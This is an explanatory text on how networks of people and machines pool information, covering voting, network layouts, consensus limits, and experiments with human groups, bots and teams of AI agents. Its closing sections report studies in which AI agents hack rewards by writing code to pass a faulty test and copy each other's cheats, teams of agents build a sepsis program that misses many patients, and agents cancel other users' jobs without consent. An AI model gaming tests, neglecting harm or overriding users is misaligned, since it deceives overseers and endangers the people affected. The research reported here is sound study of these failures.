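Groups can also gain by pooling opinions that are easy to hand over, such as votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 voters it is right about 98 per cent of the time. (If each voter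 is right only 40 per cent of the time, 101 of them are right about 2 per cent of the time, so a large group can also be reliably wrong.)

Condorcet's result favours having many voters, but one person can still count the votes in one place. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) says that the information for a collective decision almost always starts out scattered across a population, while the computation can be anything from fully central to fully distributed. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, only the bidders know what they would pay, but a single auctioneer collects the bids and names the winner.

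The gain also depends on independence. Suppose *n* people estimate the length of a bridge. Their estimates are right on average, each has a variance (the average squared error) of σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*).

If each person is typically off by 10 metres, σ² is 100. The average of a hundred independent estimates has a variance of 1, so it is typically off by 1 metre. If the estimates' errors instead have a correlation ρ of 0.2, the variance is 20.8 and the typical error is 4.6 metres. Averaging a million such estimates only reduces the typical error to 4.5 metres, the same as averaging five independent ones.

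A correlation like this could arise if everybody relied partly on the same guidebook. As with the walkers in the maze, averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If everybody copied the guidebook, ρ would be 1 and the average would be no better than one person's guess. Similarly, if 101 voters all follow one adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 60 per cent of the time, which is less often than the majority of three independent voters who are each that accurate.

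A global network makes it easier to collect people's opinions, but it also makes it easier for everyone to read the same page before they answer. Whoever writes that page can shift the collective answer without giving orders.

### Links, steps and load

The members of a network must be able to reach each other to pool what they know. For example, 1,000 computers might each have one message for every other. In a star, one computer is the hub and the rest link only to it. In a ring, each computer links to two neighbours. In a full mesh, every computer links to every other.

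| | Star | Ring | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links needed | 999 | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Diameter (most steps between any two) | 2 | 500 | 1 |
| Messages the busiest computer has to forward | 997,002 | 249,001 | 0 |
| Worst effect of losing one computer | Without the hub, nobody can reach anybody | The longest route grows to 998 steps | The others notice nothing |

The star needs few links and is quick, but it overloads the hub and depends on it completely. The ring shares the work evenly, but its computers together forward 249 million messages, compared with just under a million in the star. The mesh is best on everything except the number of links, since *n* nodes need *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 of them, which for eight billion people is 32 billion billion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the same comparison to explain why firms have headquarters.

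These are extreme cases, and a network with random links avoids most of their faults. If each of *N* nodes has *k* links to others chosen at random, the average distance between two nodes is roughly log *N* ÷ log *k*. For 1,000 computers with ten links each, that is about three steps. The network needs only 5,000 links, and each computer forwards about 2,000 messages. It has no hub, and losing any one computer makes little difference. A network can therefore work without a centre, using fairly few links and little forwarding, provided its nodes can work out which way to send a message without a map of the whole network.

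### Signal delay

Steps take time, and distance sets a minimum that no design can avoid. Two places on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least a tenth of a second to get there and a reply takes as long to come back. (Real cables follow longer routes, and the equipment along the way adds to the delay.)

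A human brain is about 15 centimetres across. At 10 metres a second, a plausible speed for a nerve fibre that connects distant parts of the cortex, a signal crosses it in 15 thousandths of a second. A signal takes only about seven times as long to reach the other side of the world. Some thin nerve fibres carry signals at about a metre a second, and at that speed a signal would take longer to cross the brain than light takes to make that journey. Delay therefore doesn't stop a planetary network from working at the pace of human thought.

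The same tenth of a second is a very long time for computers. A signal can cross a 200-metre data centre in a millionth of a second, a hundred thousand times faster. Even over such short distances, *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* found that the time spent on communication can cancel the gain from adding processors. Calculations whose parts need constant contact therefore tend to run in one building, while those that split into separate pieces can run anywhere.

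Delay also limits a distant controller. A question and answer take a fifth of a second to go round the world, and in that time a car on a motorway travels about six metres, so it can't wait for permission to brake. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions would be better in such cases even if machines made every decision. But a controller can send the car rules in advance, so the need for quick local reactions doesn't rule out central command.

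### Reaching agreement

Sometimes the members of a network have to settle on a single answer, for example about who owns a house. A central office can decide by itself, but computers without one have to agree by exchanging messages. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement.

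Agreement is difficult because a crashed computer looks just like a slow one to the others. Suppose five computers are choosing between two answers, two have voted for each, and the fifth is silent. If it has crashed, the rest should go ahead without it. But it may only be slow, and it may already have counted the votes, including its own, and acted on the result. The others therefore risk waiting for ever if they wait and contradicting it if they go ahead. Engineers get round the proof by setting time limits or by letting the computers break deadlocks at random. In practice the computers then nearly always agree, though nobody can guarantee how long they will take.

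Some computers may also send false messages, because of a fault or because an attacker has taken them over. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers to agree when *f* of them may send false messages. Three computers can't tolerate even one. If A sends B "yes", and C reports to B that A sent it "no", B can't work out whether A sent two different answers or C's report is false. A fourth computer gives B another report to compare. A thousand computers can tolerate 333 that send false messages. Signatures that nobody can forge relax the limit when messages arrive on time, but not when delays are unpredictable.

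The rule depends on everyone knowing who the members are. On an open network, one attacker can pose as thousands of computers and outvote the rest. To prevent this, either someone has to check identities, which may bring back a central authority, or taking part has to be expensive. Bitcoin makes it expensive by tying each participant's influence to the computing power it contributes.

Another limit, the CAP theorem, applies when a connection breaks. It is named after consistency, availability and partition (the break in the network). The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Lynch proved a version in 2002. Suppose a bank keeps copies of an account containing 100 euros in Madrid and Wellington. The connection fails, and a woman withdraws the whole sum in Madrid. When her husband asks for 100 euros in Wellington, the computer there can pay him and risk an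 overdraft, or refuse until the connection returns. While the connection is down, it can't both answer every request and always be right.

The CAP theorem also limits centralised systems, although people sometimes count it as a drawback of having no centre. If the bank had a single computer in Madrid, the husband in Wellington still couldn't withdraw money when the connection failed. A centralised bank puts accurate balances ahead of access, whereas a bank with copies of its records can choose case by case and perhaps pay out small sums.

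Many working systems compromise by choosing a temporary leader. One computer proposes the answers and the others confirm them. If the leader stops responding, the others elect a new one. The network therefore has a centre of command at any moment, but it does not depend on any particular computer to fill that role.

### Hubs that nobody planned

A network can also acquire centres without anybody choosing them. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described one way this can happen, called preferential attachment. New nodes join one at a time, and each makes a few links to existing nodes. A node with twenty links is twice as likely to receive a new link as a node with ten. This is plausible for the web, because people link to pages they have heard of.

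In this model, a node's number of links grows with the square root of the size of the network. If each new node makes *m* links, the node that arrived in position *i* has on average about *m* × √(*N* ÷ *i*) links once there are *N* nodes. With *m* at 2 and *N* at a million, the hundredth node has about 200 links, while one that arrived halfway through has about three. The early node has more links only because it arrived earlier, and new nodes linked to it without any coordination.

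The outcome is a power law, in which the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to *k*^−*g* for some number *g*. *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, gives *g* as about 2.1 for the World Wide Web. Pages with ten times as many links are then about 126 times rarer, but a web of billions of pages still has some enormous hubs.

In 2000, Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Barabási tested how such hubs affect a network's resilience. They removed nodes from computer models and from maps of the internet and the web, and measured the change in average distance between the remaining nodes. In a model with a power law, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random barely changed the distance, because most nodes have few links, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. On their map of the internet, removing 2.5 per cent of the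 nodes at random had no effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the distance.

A network of this kind would pass a test that removed one part at a time, even though it depends heavily on a small group of hubs. Random failures would usually do little damage, but an attacker who knew which parts were hubs could do a lot. Seizing the hubs would also be an efficient way to monitor the network, since much of the traffic passes through them.

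In 2019, Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset doubted that power laws are as common as this work had led people to think. They tested nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and society, and only 4 per cent met their strictest standard for a power law. For most of the networks, a log-normal distribution fitted as well or better. This is a good reason not to apply the exact figures from Barabási and Albert's model to an unmeasured network, but a weaker reason to doubt that hubs exist, because a log-normal network can also have a few nodes with far more links than the rest.

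### Hibbard's large machines

People make poor hubs because their time is limited. Hibbard estimates that a person can know about 200 others well and follow one or two conversations at once. He therefore concludes in *Large Machines in the Global Brain* that the largest nodes will eventually have to be machines.

His argument starts from mammal brains. From mice to whales, larger brains have just enough extra connections per nerve cell to keep the average distance between cells at about 2.6 steps. (Hibbard calls this average the diameter, which more often means the longest distance.) He thinks the distance has to stay short because a nerve cell can learn from feedback only while the stimulus is still present. A global brain would need short distances too, but log *N* ÷ log *k* grows with the network unless *k* grows too. Since people can't keep adding links, Hibbard concludes that machines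 must.

For eight billion people with 200 random links each, the formula gives 4.3 steps. The popular figure for human acquaintance is six, and real distances are longer partly because a person's friends tend to know each other. Reducing the distance to 2.6 steps would require about 6,400 links per person, far more than anyone could maintain socially. If a global brain has to be as tightly connected as a mammal's, Hibbard is right that people can't provide the connections by themselves.

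It is less clear that it has to be. The distance grows without limit, as Hibbard says, but so slowly that a population a thousand times larger would add only 1.3 steps. People can also learn from late feedback, because they remember what they did or write it down. Hibbard argues that memory is finite, so it can't make up for unlimited delay, but this matters much less for a brain confined to a planet than for one that grows forever.

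Hibbard also expects one machine to do most of the connecting. He argues that an intelligent server's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, so people will choose the largest. It would hold conversations with nearly everyone at once, putting any two people two steps apart. It would be an excellent matchmaker and an almost infallible investor, because it would know what everybody wanted. Hibbard sees the danger in this, and wants designers to build such machines to care about human happiness and the public to resist companies and governments that build selfish ones.

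The monopoly comes from his view of the market, though, and the mathematics doesn't require it. A mammal's brain keeps the paths between its nerve cells short without any one cell that connects to all the others, and a network of machines could do the same. If a thousand servers had eight million users each, and every server were linked to every other, any two people would be within three steps. Connecting the servers would take the same 499,500 links as the mesh of 1,000 computers, and each server would connect directly to only one person in a thousand.

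## Experiments with networks of people and bots

Hibbard's great server would be the hub of a human network. Since the 1940s, psychologists have built small networks with and without a hub and given similar people the same task in each. These experiments show how people behave at the centre or the edge of a network, which we can't learn from mathematics.

### Five people at a table

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, built on the work of Alex Bavelas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had devised a measure of how central each position in a network is. In the experiment, which became famous through Leavitt's 1951 article, one hundred MIT students sat around a table in groups of five, with partitions between them, and could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots. Leavitt blocked some slots to make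 four patterns. The circle was a ring, and the wheel was a star with one student as its hub. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the Y, one student was linked to three others, one of whom was also linked to the fifth.

Each student had a card with five symbols out of a possible six, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to find it and make sure that everyone knew it. In any of the patterns this takes at least eight messages, four to bring the information together and four to send out the answer. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved 15 such problems. The averages were:

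| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages a group needed | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Enjoyment (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

In theory the circle should have been the fastest, because its members can exchange information in parallel and all have the answer after three steps. But the circle groups never settled on a routine, while the wheel groups usually had one by the fifth problem. Times varied so much, however, that Leavitt did not think he had properly tested speed, and the wheel was reliably faster than the circle only when he compared each group's best time.

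Nobody appointed a leader, but 23 of the 25 students in the wheel groups named the student in the middle as leader. Students in the circle who named a leader spread their choices over all five positions. The students in the middle of the wheel rated their enjoyment at 97 on average, while the averages for the positions around them ranged from 20 to 43. The outer students sent in their symbols, waited and used the answer that came back, so being in the middle of the network was enough to give a student something close to command.

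The wheel also made the group depend on the student in the middle. In one wheel group, students started sending only the symbol missing from their cards to save time. The student in the middle apparently took these symbols for answers and passed them on, which largely explains the wheel's high average number of errors. The circle groups made the most errors but corrected 61 per cent of them, a larger share than in any other pattern. Leavitt suggested that people who hear from more than one source check an answer before they accept it.

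Later experimenters, notably the American psychologist Marvin Shaw, gave groups harder problems than finding a common symbol, such as arithmetic in several steps. They found that the circle and other patterns without a hub were often faster than the wheel. The person at the hub had to solve the problem while handling too many messages, which Shaw called saturation. A hub helps most when the work is simple enough for one person to do.

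### Guesses that influence each other

Leavitt's students combined facts they knew for certain. A planetary network would also have to combine guesses, and people who see each other's guesses tend to move towards them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this affects a group's accuracy. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everybody's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

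When the students saw each other's answers, the answers became much more alike, but the group's overall estimate hardly improved. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of their range of answers, so bracketing it took about one more person on each side. The students also grew more confident. A government that consulted such a group would hear a narrow range of confident answers and might trust them too much.

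Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, which depends on diversity. The dependence is a matter of arithmetic. If all the errors are squared, then

error of the group's average = average error of its members − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 70 and 150. Their average is 110, so the group's error is 100. The members' errors are 900 and 2,500, which average 1,700, and the diversity is 1,600. If both now move halfway towards the group's average, they guess 90 and 130. Diversity falls to 400, but the members' average error falls to 500, and the group's error is still 100. A loss of diversity therefore doesn't have to make a group less accurate. The group gets worse only if its average moves away from the truth.

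Which way the average moves depends on who influences whom. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested this in an experiment that they published in 2017 and that Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes in detail. They put 1,040 people into 26 networks of 40 and asked them to estimate, for instance, the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other half one person had far more than the rest. People first answered alone. Then they twice saw the average answer of the people they had links to, and revised their own. (Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.)

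In the networks without a centre, the spread of the answers fell by 43 per cent, much as Lorenz and colleagues would have expected. But the error of the group's average also fell, by 10 per cent, and the average member's error fell by 23 per cent. In the networks with a centre, the group moved towards the central person's guess. This made the group more accurate about half the time, when that guess lay in the direction of the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

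Becker explains both results with a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person's new guess is

α × (own guess) + (1 − α) × (average guess of the people they can see).

Here α is the weight that people give to their own opinion. In a simple example, 40 people are arranged in a star, all with an α of ½, and the truth is 100. The 39 people at the edge guess 90 on average. If the person in the middle guesses 110, those at the edge move halfway towards 110, the central person moves halfway towards 90, and the group's average after one revision is 100. If the central person guesses 50, the average becomes 70. The central guess has half the weight in the revised average, however many people are at the edge.

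If everyone has the same number of links and the same α, the average guess doesn't change. It improved in the experiment because people who were nearly right revised their answers less than people who were far off, even after Becker allowed for how much each person disagreed with their neighbours. Suppose one person correctly guesses 100 and moves a tenth of the way towards a neighbour's guess of 140, while the neighbour moves halfway towards 100. Their guesses become 104 and 120, and their average falls from 120 to 112. This gives accurate people more influence without anyone having to identify them. In a star network, the effect matters little because the central person's influence outweighs it.

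This is a good answer to Lorenz and colleagues on accuracy. Becker calculated that their experiment was too small to detect the improvement the model predicts, and their groups' errors did fall slightly. But this does not address the problem of confidence, because a crowd can become a tenth more accurate and still become far too confident.

In *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), Centola said that people should talk and argue with each other instead of letting "opinion leaders rule the crowd". Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), think that whether this is better depends on the question. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that centralised influence tends to help when a few of the first guesses are far too high. In Zurich, the average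 first guess for the murders was 838, while the median was 170 and the true number was 198. A few wild guesses had pulled the average up, and a person placed at the centre by chance is unlikely to have made one of them. Across all six questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual student's guess only 21 per cent of the time.

But this is mostly an argument against plain averages. A group that gives little weight to extreme guesses gets the same protection without a central person. Also, everyone in the model used by Almaatouq and colleagues has the same chance of being in the centre, whereas outside the laboratory the people who get there may be those who most want to influence others.

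### A colouring game with bots

The experiment in Shirado and Christakis's *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017) is the closest small model of a network that combines people and computers. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each played on a network of 20 positions. The networks grew by preferential attachment, so a few positions had many more links than the rest. In some games, the researchers put bots in central positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple, could switch at any time, and could see only their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two linked players had the same colour, and players earned more the sooner this happened.

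Groups often got stuck even though everybody played sensibly. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. If either switches to orange or purple, they clash with the neighbour of that colour instead. Neither gains by switching, so the clash remains until somebody makes a move that looks pointless or even harmful from their position in the network.

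In most of the games, three bots (simple programs) replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot checked its neighbours' colours and changed its own if that would reduce its clashes. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Shirado and Christakis put the bots in the three positions with the most links, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random. They ran 20 games for each of the nine combinations of rule and position, and another 30 games without bots.

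Without bots, 20 of the 30 groups finished in time, and the median time was 232 seconds. When the bots had the best-connected positions and acted at random 10 per cent of the time, 17 of 20 groups finished, and the median fell to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of position and randomness made a reliable difference. The successful bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions.

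Central bots that never acted at random made the people around them more rigid too, so clashes that no single player could resolve lasted longer. Central bots that acted at random 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. Bots that did so 10 per cent of the time broke deadlocks and also changed how people played with each other, which reduced lasting clashes even between people not linked to a bot.

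Since there were nine combinations, one of them might have done well by luck. Chance would produce a difference as large as the successful combination's in about 1.5 per cent of comparisons, which is not overwhelming evidence when there are nine. But other results support the finding. In the games without bots, groups did best when their best-connected members occasionally made a bad choice. Shirado and Christakis also ran an experiment in which 340 people knew they were playing with bots, and the solving times were about the same.

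The condition most relevant to the global brain used no bots. Shirado and Christakis worked out the possible solutions for each network in advance and gave the three central positions fixed colours from one of those solutions. Choosing these colours required knowledge of the whole network, yet fixing them helped no more than the 10 per cent bots, which saw only their neighbours.

The comparison is a little unfair to central control, which set the colours of only three of the twenty positions. A controller that knew the whole solution and could set every colour would have finished at once. The bots also depended on someone with a view of the whole network, because they sped up the game only in the best-connected positions, and Shirado and Christakis needed a map to put them there.

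Wider communication can also help people who lack an overview. In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, 20 players had to agree on a single choice while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Being able to message their neighbours did not improve their results, but being able to message everyone improved them significantly. A channel that reaches everyone does not control its users, although its owner could read or block their messages.

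Bots can also influence a group by changing who has links to whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which a group does best if its members contribute to a common good, but each is tempted to leave the contributing to others. Bots with only local knowledge intervened in the players' choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, compared five layouts for 24 people in a similar game and found no significant difference in contributions. Together, the two experiments suggest that changing people's links as they play matters more than the layout they start with. A social media company, which sets the rules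 for suggesting whom to follow, can influence its users in much the same way.

### People and language models

These bots followed rules that fit into a sentence or two, but newer experiments use language models. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues tested whether ideas become more alike when some members of a network are AI. They arranged 25 positions in a square grid and started with a short story about John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new person or OpenAI's GPT-4o filled each position, chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. One network had only people, one had only AI, and one had both. In all, 879 people took part.

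The AI-only stories were the most varied at first, but became more alike as they drifted towards the same themes, especially outer space. People kept coming back to John, the cat and the keys. The mixed network began with about as little variety as the human one and ended with the most of the three. Shiiku and colleagues think that the people supplied continuity and the AI supplied novelty. But human raters gave the mixed network the lowest average score for creativity, 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the people and 3.6 for the AI, though the mixed network's ratings rose over time.

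Each condition produced 625 stories, the output of one grid over 25 rounds, so a second run might have turned out differently. The AI members were all the same model and shared its habits. Shiiku and colleagues changed who filled the positions in the grid but not its layout, so their experiment didn't test how an AI hub would affect a group's ideas.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which help from AI made individual writers more creative but their stories more alike. The writers in that experiment could not build on each other's work. AI may therefore make ideas more alike when people consult it separately than when they also respond to each other, but the two papers' experiments differ too much in design to confirm this.

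Machines can also bring ideas together without being a central hub. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of such experiments, simple bots sped up a group's search by relaying ideas into distant parts of its network. This is some evidence against Hibbard's view that one machine would have to make most of the connections.

### From forty people to billions

The largest of these networks had 40 members. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, an early follow-up to Leavitt's work, describes his kind of experiment as stripped of large-scale complexities. This simplicity lets us tell that the layout caused the differences, but it also means some of the results may not hold for a planet.

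The influence of a central opinion probably does carry over to a planetary population. In a network where everyone has the same number of links and the same α, one person's share of the influence shrinks from a fortieth to an eight-billionth as the group grows from 40 people to eight billion. In the star with an α of ½, the person in the middle has half of the influence at either size, as long as the others listen, so a larger population gives no protection against a dominant hub.

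Saturation may be less of a problem for an AI hub. It could handle far more messages than a person, so it might do well on complex tasks that overloaded the people in Shaw's experiments.

The colouring game is harder to scale up. Three bots in a network of 20 make up 15 per cent of its members, and the same share of eight billion would be 1.2 billion bots. Nobody has tested whether a much smaller share would be enough.

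The players in most of these experiments also wanted the same thing. Everyone in the colouring game earned more if the group finished sooner, and nobody in Zurich could earn more by misleading the others. A person or company at the hub of a real network may gain by deceiving the rest. They also have years to learn how, whereas the colouring game lasted five minutes.

The researchers had more power than any hub. Even when no player directed the others, the researchers chose the layout, set the rewards, collected the data and could stop the game.

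## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can control teams of AI agents even more closely than groups of people. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Researchers can copy one model as often as they like, write every copy's instructions, and give the same job to a single agent, a team of equals and a team with a coordinator.

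### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made one of the broadest comparisons. They tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- *Independent*: the agents could not communicate, and their answers were simply joined together.
- *Centralised*: an orchestrator divided up the task, checked the results and combined them.
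- *Decentralised*: every agent could talk to every other, and they debated until they reached a consensus.
- *Hybrid*: there was an orchestrator, but the agents also had some direct contact.

The main comparison used at most four agents per team. On five of the tasks, the average percentages of problems solved were roughly:

| | Alone | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
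| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work splits easily. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft takes a short chain of steps. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, which left only the last step for a third.

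The centralised and decentralised teams were never more than five points apart in the table, and neither was consistently better. Both beat the independent teams on all five tasks, so exchanging and checking work mattered more than having one agent in charge.

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work errors caused as they spread through a team. Compared with a single agent, the estimate was 4.4 times as high for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. These estimates are weaker evidence that a centre makes a system safer than they may appear, because Kim and colleagues put the teams' error rates, measured by failed tasks, at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The estimate of extra work also did not help to predict success once they took other features of the teams into account.

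Each team had the same total amount of computing as the single agent. This is a fair test of organisation, but it removes an advantage of a planetary network, which would gain computing power as it grew. When the total is fixed, conversation between agents uses computing that they could have applied to the problem. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while the centralised and decentralised teams took about 27.

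Teamwork also helped less once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the problems. This result held up best in the statistical checks. Newer models would probably gain less from teamwork on the same tasks, though people now give them harder tasks.

Other experiments with teams that organise themselves have had mixed results. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that such teams consistently did worse than their best member, by up to 41 per cent, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of coordinating agents. A hybrid method in which agents worked in sequence beat a central coordinator by 14 per cent and a fully decentralised method by 44 per cent. With weaker models, a fixed structure worked better.

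### Safety as nobody's job

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with individual agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but kept less closely to the standards of behaviour set for the models.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than 1,000 dollars.

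The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, because no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The basic team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program, and the programmers had no direct contact with each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's program. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with two less capable models the gaps were only 1 and 5 points.

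Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they noticed less harm, and they were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller and the same behaviours accounted for only about a sixth of it.

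More communication did not reliably help. With Mythos Preview, a group chat added 54 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught, but with Opus 4.6 it slightly lowered that share. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or making them report concerns to the manager.

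In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work and made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, the specification alone raised the share of cases caught by an average of 15 percentage points, the safety lead alone by 26, and the two together by 32. The combination also helped on the news task, and a similar one helped teams that wrote consulting proposals.

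These results are sometimes evidence against decentralisation, but the unsafe team already had a manager at its hub. The manager directed the work, yet nobody had the job of checking that the finished program was safe. The study therefore shows that a system can have a centre and still neglect the whole. (It also covers only Claude models, and takes the single agent's choices as the standard of good behaviour.)

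### One agent for everyone, or one each

Srinivasan's agents all had the same goals, but the users of a planetary network would often want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator that served every user against a team in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. It used up to five models in each setting.

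In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight, and the budget was too small to run all the jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64 per cent. Separate agents reached 30 per cent if they could send each other messages and 7 per cent if they could not.

Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead overstepped, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent several times a night. The group's score was usually higher on those nights, so a high score did not mean every user had been treated fairly.

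The coordinator also did better in the other settings, though not always by much. In the group orders, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

This is good evidence that one agent can manage a shared resource better than many. But the coordinator had access to every user's request, and a planetary version would have the same dangerous knowledge as Hibbard's great server. The coordinator's success also depended on the researchers deciding how much each job was worth. A real population would disagree about that, and people whose jobs the coordinator had cancelled might prefer to have their own agents.

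### How cheating spreads

Separate agents can also pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The rules prohibited writing code just to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task honestly.

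Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An automatic check that relied on the faulty test decided what to accept, so in this case a central authority helped the cheating to spread.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which no authority accepted or rejected anything. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

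Copying may not explain all of this difference, because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours once cheating began to spread. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test made 14 per cent of agents cheat. But the team experiments, in which Vaid chose what the agents saw, leave little doubt that agents copy each other.

When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. The networks were especially vulnerable because all their agents were copies of one model and shared its weaknesses. A network of different models might have contained the cheating better, but Vaid did not test one.

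In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the large networks, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds with warnings and 30 per cent without them. In a smaller experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82 per cent did if it was marked as accepted. Neighbours can therefore protect each other without a controller, but this is much harder once a trusted authority has approved a cheat.

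### Coordinators and rulers

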